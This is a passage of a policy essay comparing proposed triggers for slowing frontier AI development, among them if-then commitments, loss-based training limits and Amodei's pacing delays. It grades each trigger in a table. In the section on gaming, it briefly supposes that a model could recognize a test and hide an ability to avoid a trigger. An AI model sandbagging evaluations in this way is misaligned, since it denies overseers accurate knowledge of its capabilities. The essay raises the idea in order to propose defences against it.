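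Ball's scheme has clear triggers for punishing reckless developers and negligent regulators. Neither punishment would slow AI down if every developer were careful and the technology became dangerous anyway.

Cowen asks the people who disagree with him for a peer-reviewed model and for predictions that investors could use, but he hasn't committed to supporting any policy if they produce either. Even if they produced both, he could still argue that the United States had to stay ahead of China.

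### Who changed their minds in 2026?

Smith is the clearest case among the skeptics of planning. In 2023 he argued that language models couldn't threaten humanity because all they could do was talk to people. In *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, an early 2026 post on his blog, Noahpinion, he admits that he overlooked something simple. Code is a language too, and it is easier to learn than most because anyone can check whether it works. A model that writes and runs software doesn't have to persuade a person to act. (He adds that part of his recent gloom came from a bad mood, because his rabbit was sick.)

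He now worries that farm machinery will run on AI-written software that few people know how to repair. His greatest fear is a terrorist who uses AI to design viruses and then hacks automated laboratories to make them. Part of his evidence is a test on practical laboratory problems, in which expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties and OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. Answering questions is easier than making a virus, so the test is weaker evidence of what a novice could do in a laboratory.

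Smith's old view suggested a good condition for reconsidering it, but he never wrote it down. If he had promised in 2023 to reconsider once language models could act without a person in between, the spread of coding agents would have met that condition. Other incrementalists could set their own condition by writing down the limitation of current AI that reassures them most and promising to reconsider if it disappears.

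His views on policy have changed less than his fears. In November he doubted that people should be arguing about whether to slow AI down to stop self-improvement. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, observes that the case for imminent superintelligence combines claims about where AI is heading with claims about speed and scale. His position is consistent because a person can accept the direction and still think there is time, and the case for drastic measures depends heavily on the speed.

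Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, went further on policy and called for a coordinated slowdown in September. Over the previous few months, he had become convinced that investing in safety wasn't enough. According to Smith's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026), his reasons were the Hugging Face attack and the possibility that AI would soon improve itself without human help. On November 30 he announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). He wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days (Parekh, 2026, *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). METR's latest estimate is that time horizons double about every 110 days, so a 14-day wait is roughly an eighth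 of the doubling time and a 90-day wait is about four fifths.

*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes this speed limit as a way to prevent full recursive self-improvement, the same target Narayanan named in September. So a leading critic of drastic measures and the head of a company that fears superintelligence now roughly agree on what to regulate.

Amodei still rejects a pause, but he says that if Anthropic came to believe AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland quotes this remark and argues for pausing as soon as possible, because he expects that making superintelligence safe will take many years. Stopping is a drastic response, but it depends on what one company believes, and outsiders could hardly tell when Anthropic had come to that belief.

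A society without agreed triggers will still react to something, and it may be whichever warning happens to spread. Public opinion moved because of events that nobody had chosen as triggers. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that it and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. Smith points out that other researchers had been resigning with similar warnings for years, and he isn't sure why this one spread so much further. Even Yglesias, who had long written about AI safety, admits in *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I.* (2026) that he didn't think much of the resignation at first.

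In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) expects governments to try to control the speed of AI development soon. He argues that unless people work out the mechanisms now, policymakers will adopt flawed ones later. He also considers a full pause a blunder, so incrementalists could take his advice without giving up their main position.

### Deciding in advance

In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), Holden Karnofsky proposed a general form for such decisions. A developer promises to have certain protections in place if a model has a particular dangerous ability, and to delay developing or releasing the model if those protections aren't ready. His main example is a model that could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. Someone who thinks that ability is decades away gives up almost nothing by agreeing. People who disagree about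 the future can therefore accept the same commitment, an advantage Lindblom would have recognized.

One such commitment took effect in May 2025. Anthropic applied stricter security and safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold for help with such weapons. Companies that act when they can't rule out a danger provide protection earlier than if they waited for proof, but they also raise more false alarms.

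If-then commitments require someone to name the dangerous ability. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a trigger that avoids this. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text. Its loss is a score that falls as its predictions improve, and perplexity expresses this score as a number of options. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.99 means that the model's average uncertainty is equivalent to a choice among 2.7 equally likely fragments, and a loss of 0.69 is equivalent to a choice between two.

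GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began solving open mathematics problems at about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Pachocki, the chief scientist, expects more transformative abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68 but says he doesn't know what they will be. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, quotes Pachocki's plan for developers to agree on a first limit and not cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in their ability to monitor AI. This plan has an advantage under radical uncertainty, because the companies could agree to stop without first agreeing on what they were afraid of.

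Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a broader version of the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30. They want limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and they would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. The limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improved. Downes (2026), in a commentary on the essay, thinks this amounts to having no limits. That goes too far, since limits that rise only after such improvements would still restrain developers until then. But developers shouldn't be the ones to decide when the improvements are sufficient, and The Rupture Brief notes that OpenAI's essay names no outside verifier. OpenAI did pause the training and evaluation of its top models in September, at what it called a real competitive disadvantage, but it made that decision itself and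 could also decide to resume.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to basing a limit on loss. Loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good results. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability. If companies limited only pretraining, they would probably put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns could be more dangerous.

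The companies' figures also aren't comparable. Each company tests its models on its own private code, and Davidmanheim adds that Anthropic's models split text into more fragments per word. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 100. If one splits the passage into 100 fragments and the other into 130, their losses per fragment are 1.0 and 0.77. The second would seem much closer to the limit although it predicted the passage no better. Measuring loss per character on a shared text would fix this, but an outside body would have to keep the text secret so that companies couldn't train on it.

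### How the triggers compare

The grades below are judgments, and they apply to the trigger, not to the author's wider argument.

| Author | Nearest thing to a trigger | Named | Observable | Specific response | Early enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | Strong AGI within a decade | Yes | Mostly | No | No |
| Narayanan, 2026 | Full recursive self-improvement | Yes | Not yet | Partly | Possibly |
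| Thierer | Immediate, irreversible catastrophe | Yes | Partly | Partly | Rarely |
| Toner, on misuse | Dangerous ability in a leading model | Yes | Yes, with testing | Yes | For software repairs |
| Toner, on takeover | None | No | No | Partly | Unclear |
| Buterin | Warning signs from AI near superintelligence | Partly | Partly | Yes | Only if the chips are ready |
| Ball | Reckless developer or negligent regulator | Yes | Yes | Yes, but mild | No |
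| Cowen | Refereed model or predictions for investors | Partly | Mostly | No | Unclear |
| Amodei | Belief that AI can't be built safely | Yes | No | Yes | Unclear |
| Karnofsky | Ability to help novices build terrible weapons | Yes | Yes, with testing | Yes | If tests find it in time |
| Pachocki | Loss at an agreed limit | Limit not set | Inside each company | Yes | Probably |

Toner and Ball propose fairly mild responses to clear events. The most drastic responses, Buterin's and Amodei's, depend on events that people would struggle to recognize. An incrementalist could improve on these proposals by starting with Toner's trigger for misuse and adding a stronger response to use if defenders aren't ready when the delay ends.

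### Are fixed triggers too easy to game?

Incrementalists can defend their vagueness by arguing that companies would game any fixed trigger, and Kaplan's example of reinforcement learning supports them. A model might also avoid setting off the trigger by recognizing a test and hiding an ability. But having no trigger makes evasion even easier, because a company or government can explain away each alarming event after it happens. A second limit on the finished model would give companies less reason to switch from pretraining to reinforcement learning, and outside evaluators with access to a company's systems could look for hidden abilities. Legislators can also revise a trigger every year, provided they do so before a model reaches it.

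The other objection is that a trigger might go off by mistake. Suppose that one model in twenty is dangerous, and that a test flags 90% of the dangerous models but also 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, the test would flag 45 dangerous ones and 95 safe ones, so about two thirds of the alarms would be false.

Alarms this unreliable could justify a short delay, though they would be a terrible basis for a permanent ban. Acting on every alarm means 140 delays to stop 45 dangerous models, which is worthwhile if stopping a dangerous model prevents a little over three times as much harm as one delay causes. A six-week delay would usually meet that condition easily if the danger was a large cyberattack or an epidemic. Going without most of the world's computing power for two years would require much better evidence.

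Hasty reactions can also happen without fixed triggers, as the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models suggests. If triggers were arranged in steps, an early sign such as falling loss could lead to an inspection, and only the inspectors' findings could lead to a pause.
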